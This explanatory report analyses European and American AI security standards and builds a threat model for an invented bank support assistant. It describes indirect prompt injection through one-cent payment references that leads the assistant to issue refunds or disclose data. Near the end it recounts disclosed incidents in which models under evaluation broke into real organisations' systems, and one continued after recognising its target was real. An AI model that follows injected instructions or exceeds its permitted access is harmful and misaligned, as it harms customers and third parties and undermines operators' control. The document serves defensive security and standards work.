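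Two other provisions give the auditor a better argument. Provision 5.2.1-4.2 requires Developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. Provision 5.1.2-5 requires Data Custodians, who control permissions for the data and its integrity, to ensure that the intended use of the system is appropriate to the sensitivity of its training data. Both depend on risk, but they start from a fact about the data, such as the confidentiality of patient records, instead of the company's attitude to losses. "Proportionate" is still vague, though a line in the terms of use would be hard to defend as proportionate protection for patient records.

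EN 304 223 also has some requirements that apply to every system, whatever its risk. The weather company and the hospital both have to keep an inventory of their assets and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. This is reasonable because both measures require few resources and help against almost any attack.

### Alternative measures in prEN 18282

Principle 3 of the draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), accepts a justified alternative only where a technique is "not reasonably attainable". A high tolerance for risk would not be enough. The hospital would have to explain, for example, that differential privacy made the model's predictions too inaccurate to use, and that it had withheld the model's confidence scores instead. Withholding them makes membership inference harder, though not impossible, and an auditor could test how much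 harder.

Principle 3 is therefore the stricter of the two rules, but it leaves open whether an effective but expensive technique counts as unattainable. If it does, cost still indirectly affects what the rule requires.

The principle is also weaker because it is in the introduction, which is informative under the drafting rules, and because it uses "can" instead of "may", the verb that gives permission. A strict auditor could therefore argue that a provider who departs from a "shall" in the clause on measures does not conform, whatever the introduction allows. The provider would reply that, according to CEN-CENELEC, the document "needs to be interpreted and applied" in accordance with its principles. The committee could settle this by moving the principle into a numbered clause, but the Commission would still have to accept that much latitude before citing the standard.

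The weather company can't use Principle 3, because the test is attainable, even though it is pointless. It would have to rely on the draft's clause on deciding which risks are relevant. CEN-CENELEC's definition of "exposure-restricted data" would help, which covers data that represent an unacceptable risk when exposed to unauthorised parties. Patient records clearly meet this definition, unlike published weather readings. A power company's readings from its own wind farm are harder to classify, because someone has to decide whether exposing them would be an unacceptable risk.

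### A study that scored gaps in existing frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a preprint, attempts to measure what goes wrong when organisations use general AI frameworks as security guidance. It covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), and the EU's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI.

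Five researchers read the three documents line by line and noted every passage that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mostly of the more serious concerns, and the researchers kept a concern only if at least three of the four accepted it.

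They found 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The largest group was 60 "under-defined processes", where a document lacks instructions a reader would need. Another 33 were ambiguous specifications, such as NIST's undefined phrase "acceptable limits".

The headline figures are much less reliable than these counts. The formula behind the NIST framework's 69.23% gives only the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high, although the figure is described in the abstract as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves unaddressed. A document whose only flaw was serious would score 100%, compared with 10% for one with ten serious flaws and ninety trivial ones.

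The preprint's own counts don't reproduce the percentages either:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |

The researchers may have used two different cut-offs for "high". However, their counts show the three frameworks almost level, without the supposedly large gap in the ICO toolkit. A later passage gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

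Two other scores have a deeper problem. One measures each root cause's share of a framework's total risk, and the preprint reports an average share of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for each of the other two frameworks. Because the shares add up to 1, their average depends only on the number of root causes, which is three for ALTAI and four for each of the others, whatever the documents contain.

The other score is meant to measure exposure to attack, and ALTAI has the highest, at 0.51. The score combines each root cause's share of the concerns with its share of the risk, so it rises when most concerns have the same cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 do. Having many concerns with the same cause has no obvious connection with how easily someone could attack a system.

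The counts of vague passages modestly support the case for a fixed list. The researchers treated missing detail as a flaw from the start, so any framework that leaves decisions to its users was bound to do badly. They did not examine whether organisations that used these frameworks suffered more attacks. They also acknowledge that security is a side issue in the frameworks they chose, which did not include EN 304 223 or prEN 18282.

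The ICO toolkit advises organisations to consult their data protection officer about the legal basis for processing data. The researchers first classed this advice as unenforceable because it was too vague, but after talking to the experts, they accepted that an organisation could make it enforceable by documenting the consultation. A written record can make even a vague rule checkable, and the best-known way of combining a fixed list of requirements with each system's individual risk depends on such records.

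### Baselines with recorded tailoring

A baseline is a standard set of controls that an organisation starts from and can then tailor by adding, removing or adjusting controls, as long as it records its reasons. ISO/IEC 27001 works similarly. A company chooses controls based on its own risk assessment, compares them with the 93 in the standard's annex, and must use a document called the Statement of Applicability to justify every annex control it leaves out.

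The weather company could remove a control against membership inference by writing one sentence, "All training data is public", which the auditor could check in a few minutes. The hospital's justification for removing it would be much less convincing. If the hospital forgot about membership inference, the control would stay in its set. Under ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1.3, by contrast, an operator that overlooks a threat isn't required to control it.

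American federal agencies use baselines on a large scale. A companion to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, sets three baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Each agency rates its own systems by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. An agency can still rate a system too low, but it must put the rating in writing and base it on published definitions.

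### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay is a set of controls that a group of experts has already tailored to a type of system, so that each organisation doesn't have to start from the general catalogue. NIST (2026) explains the method in an outline of its first AI overlay, which covers predictive AI. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to controls in SP 800-53. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have if it applies the moderate baseline, and then tailors the controls to particular uses.

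The outline has two such uses. One model analyses sensor data to predict when machines will fail, and the other screens job applicants' CVs. They differ in much the same way as the weather company and the hospital. NIST's list of proposed controls includes differential privacy, which makes sense for a model that learns from CVs but very little sense for one that learns from pump vibrations.

The tailoring is light so far. The outline's summary table has eleven sample controls. NIST plans to add explanatory text to all of them and to recommend a value for a setting in one, the vulnerability scanning control. It does not mark any of them for a change to the requirement itself.

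NIST writes the overlays, but says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. This helps a company that wants to protect itself, but an auditor can't use an overlay unless a contract or an agency makes it binding. The assumption of moderate impact, on which NIST has asked for comments, is also a poor fit for a hospital whose system belongs in the high category.

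The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and then moved the target to April to June 2026. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the latest document listed on the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The page's title had changed because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In January, NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allowed.

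### Levels set by the attacker's strength

In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues start from the attacker and define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting model weights (the parameters of a trained model). Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises the method in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights, grouped attackers by resources and skill, and estimated how feasible each kind of theft would be for each group.

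*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs at most, and SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. A company needs SL5 if it is a priority target for a state.

RAND leaves it to the company, or a government that regulates it, to decide which attacker to prepare for. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the approach to the know-how behind AI models, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes the security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain insight from a certain adversary. The paper counts 44 ways to steal such insights, some of which need no computer, since an employee can give away an idea in a short conversation.

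This works well for a company with something a foreign intelligence service wants, but less well for the hospital, because membership inference doesn't require stealing the weights. Even if the hospital secured its servers to SL5, its model's answers to ordinary users could still reveal who its patients are.

RAND's security levels are now being turned into a standard, starting with the highest, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants are working on the standard and a technical roadmap, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and national security leaders. The standard defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber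 institutions. An auditor can't hire such an institution to test a company's defences, so a company's claim to have reached SL5 will rest on whether it has the prescribed measures and whether the standard prescribes the right ones.

### Levels of verification

OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance, uses levels differently in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). The standard is a long list of checks, each with a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is the baseline for all AI applications, and the higher levels add checks for systems that handle sensitive data or need stronger assurance. The weather company could stop at level 1, but the hospital should also meet higher-level checks.

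The organisation chooses its own level, so it can choose one that is too low. A buyer can prevent this by naming the level in the contract, which is much easier than negotiating a list of controls. But each level groups together requirements for different risks. If the weather company began to issue flood warnings, it would need strong protection against tampering and might have to move up a level, where it would also face more privacy checks. Levels therefore work best alongside tailoring, which lets the company remove those checks and record why.

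### Protection profiles

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. A *protection profile* sets out the security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. Government agencies, vendors or users may write one. They describe the threats to the product type, state their assumptions about how people will use it, and derive the requirements from both. A laboratory evaluates a product against the profile, and a national body issues the certificate.

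Whoever writes a profile analyses the threats in advance, so the vendor doesn't judge its own risk. If a profile requires strict conformance, a vendor can add requirements but can't drop any. A profile for clinical prediction models could make a membership inference test compulsory for every hospital supplier, while a profile for weather models could leave it out.

Bisconti and Galisai propose something similar for European AI standards. General standards would define the test methods, and profiles for each sector would set the thresholds. A profile for clinical tools could set a minimum disease detection rate for models, while a rail profile would use the same family of tests with different limits.

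Writing profiles and carrying out evaluations takes time, which is a serious drawback for AI because a certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and a developer may retrain a model every month. A certificate's value also depends on whether the profile's assumptions still hold. If a profile assumes that only hospital staff can query the model, the certificate is poor evidence of security once the hospital puts the model on its public website.

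### HITRUST's map of threats

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' information security, also analyses the threats on its clients' behalf. For its AI security certification, it compared 22 documents by other organisations and settled on 13 threats, from data poisoning to "excessive agency", where an AI system can do more than it should. It then mapped its requirements to these threats, and the threats to predictive, rule-based and generative models.

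Placing a system is easy because an auditor can usually establish its model type in minutes and the client has little room to argue. But HITRUST selected its threats partly by how much coverage they received in other documents, which favours well-known attacks over those that matter most to a particular client. The manual for version 11.4.0 of its framework has no separate entry for membership inference. The manual draws on sources from 2024 and earlier, so anyone who relies on it needs to check it against newer attacks.

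The type of model is also too coarse a criterion on its own. The hospital's model and the weather company's model are both predictive, so the map assigns them the same threats. To distinguish them, an assessor has to ask whether the training data includes unpublished records about people. The provider has almost as little room to argue about this as about the type of model, and the auditor can check the answer against the inventory of assets.

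## Building a threat model for one system and keeping it current

A threat model records what is worth protecting in a system, who might attack it and how, and what would happen if they succeeded. It also shows an auditor why an organisation chose some controls and left out others.

According to the headings of clauses 6 to 10 in prEN 18282, the provider first determines the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and then threats, decides which risks are relevant and whether to accept them, and finally selects measures. Clause 12 has a documentation heading for each of these stages, so each stage should produce a record that an auditor can read. The results go into the risk management system that the provider runs for the AI system as a whole, as the draft does not establish a separate one.

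In this invented example, a bank has a support assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant reads 40,000 customer messages a day, looks up account records and can refund up to €200 without anyone's approval. The bank is also considering a read-only version, which could look up the same records but not move money. A support assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but CEN-CENELEC says the draft can apply to other systems too.

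### Circumstances and assets

The first stage produces a description of how people will use the system and a list of what an attacker could want from it. CEN-CENELEC defines *circumstances* as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, and *environment* as the long-term factors around a system. By these definitions, the assistant's permanent ability to make refunds is part of the environment, while a surge of complaints after a failed payment run is a circumstance. The team needs to include both in its description but doesn't need to spend long classifying them.

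Provision 5.2.1-1 of ETSI's EN 304 223 requires the asset inventory to include how the assets depend on and connect to each other. The refund money and the customer records are obvious assets, but the bank could easily forget the system prompt, the help articles that the assistant retrieves, the chat logs and its own account with the model supplier. The bank should also check its list against Annex D of the CEN-CENELEC draft, a normative annex on assets.

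The most useful aid at this stage is a *data-flow diagram*, a drawing with boxes for people, programs and data stores, and arrows for the data passing between them. The team marks a *trust boundary* wherever data passes from someone the bank doesn't control to something the bank relies on. A customer's message to the assistant crosses a trust boundary. So does the reference line of an incoming payment. Anyone can write one by sending the customer one cent, and the assistant reads it when the customer asks about recent transactions.

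These diagrams are often wrong because the team draws the system it meant to build. An engineer working from the design document will draw the chat window but forget the payment references, because nobody thinks of them as input. Working from the live system's settings and network connections is slower but gives a more accurate diagram.

Language models also make trust boundaries harder to draw, because the customer's message, the payment references and the bank's instructions all go into one prompt. A safe rule is to trust the assistant's output no more than the least trustworthy text in its prompt. If that prompt includes a stranger's payment reference, the payment software should treat a refund request from the assistant as something the stranger could have written.

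### Vulnerabilities

The next stage produces a list of weaknesses. The bank's list could have four entries:

- The model sometimes follows instructions in text that it should only read.
- The assistant's database login can open every customer's record. Only a sentence in the system prompt tells the model to keep to the customer who has logged in.
- The payment software accepts any refund request of up to €200 from the assistant, without checking whether the bank owes the money.
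- The bank can't inspect the data on which the supplier trained the model.

The database login and the payment software have ordinary design faults that the bank's programmers could fix in a few weeks. A team that has just read about prompt injection may leave these faults out and list only the model's tendency to follow instructions, which nobody knows how to remove completely. The title of clause 7 could encourage this omission, because it refers only to "AI-specific" vulnerability. But a database login with too many permissions becomes much more dangerous when a language model uses it.

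NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, helps a team recognise weaknesses in the model itself. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and discusses the limits of known defences. A team should use the March 2025 edition, although EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted nine months later, refers to the 2023 edition.

It is debatable whether vulnerabilities should come before threats. ETSI's Technical Specification *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050, 2025) models a vulnerability as a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. Under that definition, nobody can finish listing vulnerabilities before starting on threats. CEN-CENELEC seems to expect some going back and forth, because its clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a heading for links to the other.

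### Threats

TS 104 050 defines a threat as an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on that asset, which works well as a template. Unlike "prompt injection", which only names a technique, the statement "A stranger who sends a one-cent payment makes the assistant disclose a customer's balance" includes all three parts, so the bank can start to judge how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do.

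ETSI also distinguishes between attacks that make a model *do*, *learn* or *reveal* the wrong thing. An unjustified refund belongs under "do" and a disclosed balance under "reveal". The bank doesn't train the model, but "learn" would matter if it later fine-tuned the model on old chats, because any customer could then plant examples in the training data. ETSI includes the people who provide training data in its table of actors and points out that a consumer can be one of them.

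STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, is older and more general. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team takes each arrow in the data-flow diagram and asks whether any of the six could happen there. Elevation of privilege fits the refund problem well, since a customer who injects instructions gets to use the bank's right to pay out money. But STRIDE depends on what the team already knows. Membership inference is a form of information disclosure, for example, but someone who has never heard of it won't think of it just because they are checking for information disclosure.

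MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, can supply some of the knowledge a threat model needs. It includes case studies and is run by the American non-profit MITRE. However, a team can easily paste fifty techniques from it into a spreadsheet without working out which of them could be used against its own system, and the result will look more thorough than a page of threats the team has thought through.

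The OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security threats and controls, reduces this problem by asking questions about the system and deriving the threats from the answers. The bank's answers would look roughly like this:

| Question | The bank's answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative, and does untrusted text reach it? | Yes, from customers and payment references | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
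| Who trains the model? | The supplier | A poisoned model, which the bank has to address through its choice of supplier |
| Does the system retrieve documents? | Yes, help articles | Poisoned articles |
| Who runs the model? | The supplier | Tampering with the running model, on which the bank needs assurances |
| Does the model make judgements? | Yes, on whether a complaint deserves a refund | Evasion |
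| Does the bank have sensitive training data? | No, it trains nothing | None |
| Is the model the bank's intellectual property? | No | None |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of customers' messages, including at the supplier |

The question about judgements is easy to overlook for a chatbot. A customer who invents a double charge and persuades the assistant to refund it has given false data to a system that makes a decision. His message contains no injected instructions, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would not flag it.

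The table's main danger is that a team may cross off every risk the supplier is responsible for. The OWASP AI Exchange advises organisations to take those risks into account and obtain assurance from the supplier. EN 304 223 only recommends such assurance (provision 5.1.3-3), but it requires a risk assessment for any external component (provision 5.1.2-4), which includes the language model.

Users of the OWASP questions will probably find the CEN-CENELEC draft familiar. The AI Exchange says it contributed 50 pages to the standards for the AI Act, and its founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor in that work. So agreement between the two texts on a threat is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

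A provider can't rely on the law alone for its list of threats. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) broke the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI. Most concerned processes and documents, such as the duty to have a risk management system. A company could therefore work through most of the list without learning how an attacker might get into its system.

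### Deciding which risks are relevant

This stage involves estimating the probability and harm of each threat and deciding whether it is relevant. The attacker's motive is a good place to start. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. A patient normally has no reason to fool it, but he would have one if a diagnosis entitled him to compensation from a restaurant. Every dishonest customer has a motive to fool a bank assistant that pays out money.

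Suppose the bank sees four injection attempts a day, 2% of them succeed and each success costs €200. The yearly loss is:

4 × 0.02 × €200 × 365 = €5,840

That is about 29 successful attacks a year. Many banks would readily accept such a loss, but all three inputs are unreliable. The four attempts are only those that the bank noticed. The 2% comes from testing particular attacks on a particular version of the model. The €200 is the most that one refund can cost, but the calculation doesn't account for a successful attacker asking for another.

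With one attempt a day and a success rate of 0.5%, the yearly loss would be €365. With 40 attempts a day and a success rate of 10%, it would be €292,000, which is 800 times as much. Both sets of inputs are plausible for a new system. The bank should record the range, with a source and a date for each input, because a single figure of €5,840 suggests more precision than the evidence supports.

The calculation also assumes the attempts are unrelated. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. After one success, they can reuse the message or post it on a forum. If 1,000 customers copied it in one weekend, the bank would lose €200,000, which the average from a quiet year would not have predicted.

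The read-only version loses no refunds, so this calculation puts its risk at zero, but it can still disclose data. If each of the 29 successful attempts exposed one other customer's record, and each case cost €500 in staff time and compensation, the bank would lose €14,600 a year, more than it would lose in refunds. And because the database login can open every record, a single successful attempt could expose thousands of customers' records. The number of attempts per day would then matter much less than how many records the first successful one exposed.

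The definitions in the draft could lead a team to leave out part of this harm. CEN-CENELEC takes its general definition of risk from the AI Act, and that definition covers the probability and severity of harm to anyone. But it defines *cybersecurity risk for AI systems* as potential loss or disruption, and a note refers to harm "to an organization". A bank that relied on the note could count the compensation it pays and ignore what happens to a customer whose violent ex-husband learns her new address. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the committee clearly didn't intend this, but it should still correct the note.

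### Accepting a risk

Clause 9 has a heading on risk acceptance and its link to risk control measures. The OWASP AI Exchange lists acceptance as one of four options, along with reducing the risk, transferring it to someone else (such as an insurer) and avoiding it. Choosing the read-only version avoids the refund risk, but customers then have to wait for a human to refund them.

Whoever accepts a risk should sign a statement such as "The head of customer support accepts refund losses of up to €10,000 a year until 30 June, and will review this if losses exceed €1,000 in any week". An auditor can compare that statement with the refund records, but has almost nothing to check if a spreadsheet cell contains only "Risk accepted", with no name, amount or end date.

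The draft's order can also mislead readers, because risk acceptance comes before the clause on measures, but nobody knows the residual risk until the measures are in place. The bank can accept some small risks straight away. For the rest, it has to choose its measures and repeat the estimate before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

It also matters who signs off on a loss. The head of customer support can reasonably accept a loss of refund money from his own budget. He is a poor choice to accept the disclosure of customers' records because most of the harm would fall on other people, as with ETSI's "corporate risk tolerance". A threat model can reduce this problem by recording who would bear each loss next to who accepted it.

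### Choosing measures

The five verbs and five threats in clause 10 of the draft make 25 combinations. A provider could write a paragraph for every combination and still have a poorly protected system. The bank would do better to start from its own threats and compare what each measure costs with what it achieves.

The costs in the table are invented. The first estimate is the €5,840 loss, and the pessimistic estimate is a loss of €292,000. The clerk's cost is based on 300 refunds a day, two minutes per refund and €30 an hour. The calculation generously assumes that the clerk never misses a fraud. The filter halves the attackers' success rate. The payment check reduces the average loss per successful attack from €200 to €15, because the assistant can then only refund charges that the customer has paid.

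| Measure | Cost | Refunds saved per year, first estimate | Refunds saved per year, pessimistic estimate | Priority in the read-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software checks each refund against a real charge | €8,000 once | €5,402 | €270,100 | None |
| Filter for injected instructions | €15,000 a year | €2,920 | €146,000 | Second |
| Clerk approves every refund | €109,500 a year | €5,840 | €292,000 | None |
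| Database returns only the logged-in customer's records | €12,000 once | €0 | €0 | First |

If the bank considers only refunds, the payment check ranks first. It pays for itself in about eighteen months on the first estimate and in eleven days on the pessimistic one. The ranking of the filter and the clerk depends on which estimate is right. On the first estimate, both cost more than they save, and the clerk is much worse. On the pessimistic one, the clerk saves €182,500 a year after costs and the filter saves €131,000.

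The bank can choose its measures without settling which estimate is right. With the payment check in place, even the pessimistic estimate of the loss falls to €21,900 a year. The clerk would then cost five times as much as he could save, and the filter would cost €15,000 to save €10,950. When the inputs are this uncertain, a measure that is worthwhile across the whole range is usually a better choice than one that does better only on the best guess.

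The ranking changes for the read-only version. The payment check and the clerk serve no purpose, and the restriction on the database, which saved no refunds, becomes the most important measure. The filter also matters more, because a stranger's payment reference could still make the assistant give the customer false information, such as the phone number of a fraudster who claims to work for the bank.

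The version with refunds also needs the restriction on the database, since it reads the same records. ETSI provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems be limited to what its function requires, and that the organisation assess the risks of those permissions. An assistant that answers one customer at a time doesn't need access to everyone's records. The bank therefore can't use a cost calculation to justify skipping the restriction if it wants to conform to EN 304 223.

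The payment check and the database restriction both work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) recommended this approach when it announced its new list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advised "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on the system's access and actions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found similar support among more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the field's priorities.

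Filters are still useful, especially where a permission can't be narrowed any further. But a filter works by recognising attacks, so judging its value requires an estimate of how many it misses. By contrast, the bank can check in an afternoon whether its payment software rejects a refund with no matching charge.

### When to revise the model

Under ETSI's EN 304 223, a threat model still has to be updated after launch when settings are added or changed, because provision 5.1.3-1.1 applies "at any stage of the AI lifecycle". This requirement outweighs the standard's careless definition of threat modelling as something that happens during design and development. A team that relied on the definition alone could stop updating its threat model at launch.

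The word "setting" is broad here, because CEN-CENELEC's definition of *configuration* includes system prompts and the settings that connect a model to other software. If the bank lets customers upload documents, text from strangers can enter the prompt by a new route, so the team has to add an arrow to the diagram and go through the threats again. If the bank only changes the assistant's greeting, a one-line note that the change creates no new risk should be enough. Without a quick process for harmless changes, staff will soon stop reporting any changes.

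The wording on model updates is weaker. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that Developers treat a major update like a new version of the model and test it again. It is addressed only to Developers, doesn't mention the threat model and doesn't define "major". But a new language model from the supplier could raise or lower the 2% success rate even if the bank changes nothing itself.

Provision 5.2.3-3 partly fills the gap. It requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so a bank that switches to the supplier's new model has to evaluate it. The requirement is harder to apply if the supplier replaces the model but keeps the product name. ETSI recommends that Developers offer System Operators previews and versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on a known version for a while. The bank should require these in its contract.

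The bank may also need to revise its threat model when the supplier warns it about a threat the supplier can't resolve, as provision 5.1.3-2 requires. For example, the supplier might discover that its model is more likely to obey injected instructions in long conversations. The bank could respond by ending each chat after 30 messages. But the warning has to reach someone who maintains the threat model, and a supplier's e-mails often go to the person who signed the contract.

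The bank's own duty to inform its customers has no exception for weaknesses that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about them. A sensible bank would first put its own limits in place, then tell customers what to watch out for without explaining how the attack works. ETSI should have said whether such a delay is acceptable.

The bank should also set its own triggers for review, such as a successful attack, a sharp rise in refunds or a newly published attack technique. The threat model should have an expiry date, so that somebody has to review it even if nothing seems to have happened.

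A list of assumptions makes these reviews much quicker. For each assumption, the team records how and when they checked it and what would make it false. A typical entry would be "The assistant can't reach the internet." If the only evidence is the supplier's word, the list should make that obvious.

### An assumption that nobody checked

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed incidents in which such an assumption was wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well its models could break into computer systems. The targets were supposed to be fictional, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environments. The models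 gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also connected the two cases. The incidents involved only six runs, but the earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. When Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

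A threat model could easily have missed this. A test environment full of fictional companies contains nothing worth stealing, so a team that starts from the assets inside the system will rate the risk as low. Anthropic makes the same point and writes that it needs to change how it models such threats. The assets at risk belonged to outsiders, and their safety depended on the assumption that the environment had no internet connection. Anthropic says that carefully validating the internet access paths before the tests could have helped prevent the incidents.

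This account comes from Anthropic, the company responsible, which was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The wrong setting supports this view because it explains how the models got out, but it doesn't explain everything they did afterwards. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

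### Does the standard cover attacks by the system itself?

ETSI EN 304 223 defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs", and nobody attempted that with these models. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* also assumes an attacker who crafts inputs to a deployed system. Both treat the model as the attacker's target, so neither covers a model that attacks someone else.

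Under the CEN-CENELEC draft's definitions, the models carried out attacks, but the break-ins at the three organisations were not in themselves cybersecurity incidents for the AI system. The draft defines an attack to include any attempt to gain unauthorised access to an asset, without specifying who makes it. An incident, however, has to affect, or be able to affect, the AI system or its own assets. The definition of cybersecurity for AI systems is also narrower than that of an attack, because it covers only resilience against "malicious third parties" who exploit the system's vulnerabilities. That excludes a provider's own model, which isn't a third party, and Anthropic and Irregular, which weren't malicious.

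The closest fit is ETSI's threat ontology, which applies to AI "both as a threat agent and as an attack target". It requires users to model an AI agent in adversarial mode as a kind of threat agent. ETSI was mainly thinking of criminals who use AI, and its examples include phishing and faked voices. But the template of asset, agent and adverse action also works without a criminal. For example, "a model under test gains access to a stranger's database" has all three parts. However, EN 304 223 doesn't list the ontology, even among its informative references.

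Some requirements in EN 304 223 cover the cause of the incidents. The asset inventory must include connectivity, so it should have revealed the open connection. Provision 5.2.2-3, on separate development environments, doesn't mention evaluation, but an auditor could reasonably argue that testing a model is part of developing it. An auditor who applied these provisions strictly might have found the problem without having to decide what counts as an attack.

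Gekker and colleagues list a related priority, threat modelling for "AI self-attacks", which their experts ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but not among the ten most important areas. These are attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure they run on, so the term doesn't quite fit models that break into other organisations. The lead author works for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company more business.

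There is a reasonable case for keeping the definitions narrow. If a security standard covered every harm a system might cause, it would overlap with standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and auditors would have to judge questions outside their expertise. For example, if a bank assistant misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong amount, it would not help anyone to classify that mistake as an attack.

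When an AI system gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, the victim has a security problem, whatever the cause. The organisation that runs the system is best placed to prevent such access because it controls the system's permissions and network connections. A threat model should therefore list the system itself as a possible threat agent and outsiders' property as an asset.

ETSI could achieve most of this with a small change to Provision 5.1.3-1, which requires Developers and System Operators to manage security risks "to their systems". If the wording were "to and from their systems", an auditor could ask any developer what a model under test can reach, and ask to see the result of the check.

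## Writing requirements that an auditor can check

A requirement is auditable if two competent auditors who examine the same system and the same evidence will reach the same answer. To make that possible, the wording has to settle who must act, what they must do, to what, when, what result is good enough and how someone else can verify it. For the bank's support assistant, a requirement on refunds could read:

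> Before each release of the support assistant, the bank shall send the payment software at least 20 refund requests that match no charge on the customer's account. The software shall reject all of them. The bank shall keep the requests and the responses.

| Element | In this example | Likely dispute without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The bank | The bank and its model supplier each say the test was the other's job |
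| Action | Send refund requests | The bank offers a written opinion instead of a test |
| Object | The payment software | The bank tests only the chat window |
| Condition | Before each release | The bank relies on a test from two years ago |
| Criterion | The software rejects all of them | The bank calls 19 out of 20 a pass |
| Verification | Saved requests, which the auditor can send again | The auditor has to take the bank's word |

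A requirement can have all six elements and still be useless. If a standard required the bank to paint its server room door blue before each release, every auditor would agree on whether the bank had done it, but the bank would be no more secure. The threat model has to show that meeting a requirement makes an attack harder.

### The rule on verifiable requirements

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives defines a requirement as conveying "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled and from which no deviation is permitted". The 2021 edition seems to be current, since Japan's standards bodies still refer to it (JISC/JSA, 2026).

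CENELEC applies the same rule in its guidance for committees that write harmonised standards. If anyone is to claim compliance with a document, the committee may include only requirements that are objectively verifiable. The guidance bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" because they are subjective.

A requirement can be verifiable without including a number. For example, anyone can check whether a named manager signed off a release. The requirement "the model shall be 99% secure" includes a number, but nobody could measure it.

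The guidance also makes it harder to name an actor in a harmonised standard. According to CENELEC, such a standard must not impose obligations on particular economic operators, for example by setting requirements for a company's competence or resources instead of for the product's design and properties. A committee drafting one would therefore do better to write "The payment software shall reject every refund request that matches no charge" and let the law determine who is responsible. The restriction may be one reason prEN 18282 has its organisational controls in an annex of recommendations. EN 304 223 isn't a harmonised standard, so ETSI could address Developers and System Operators by name.

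### Where the test method belongs

Like CEN, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2026) separates requirements from the rules for assessing them. The 2024 draft explains that if a committee mixes the two, a buyer who wants only the requirements can't easily use them in a contract.

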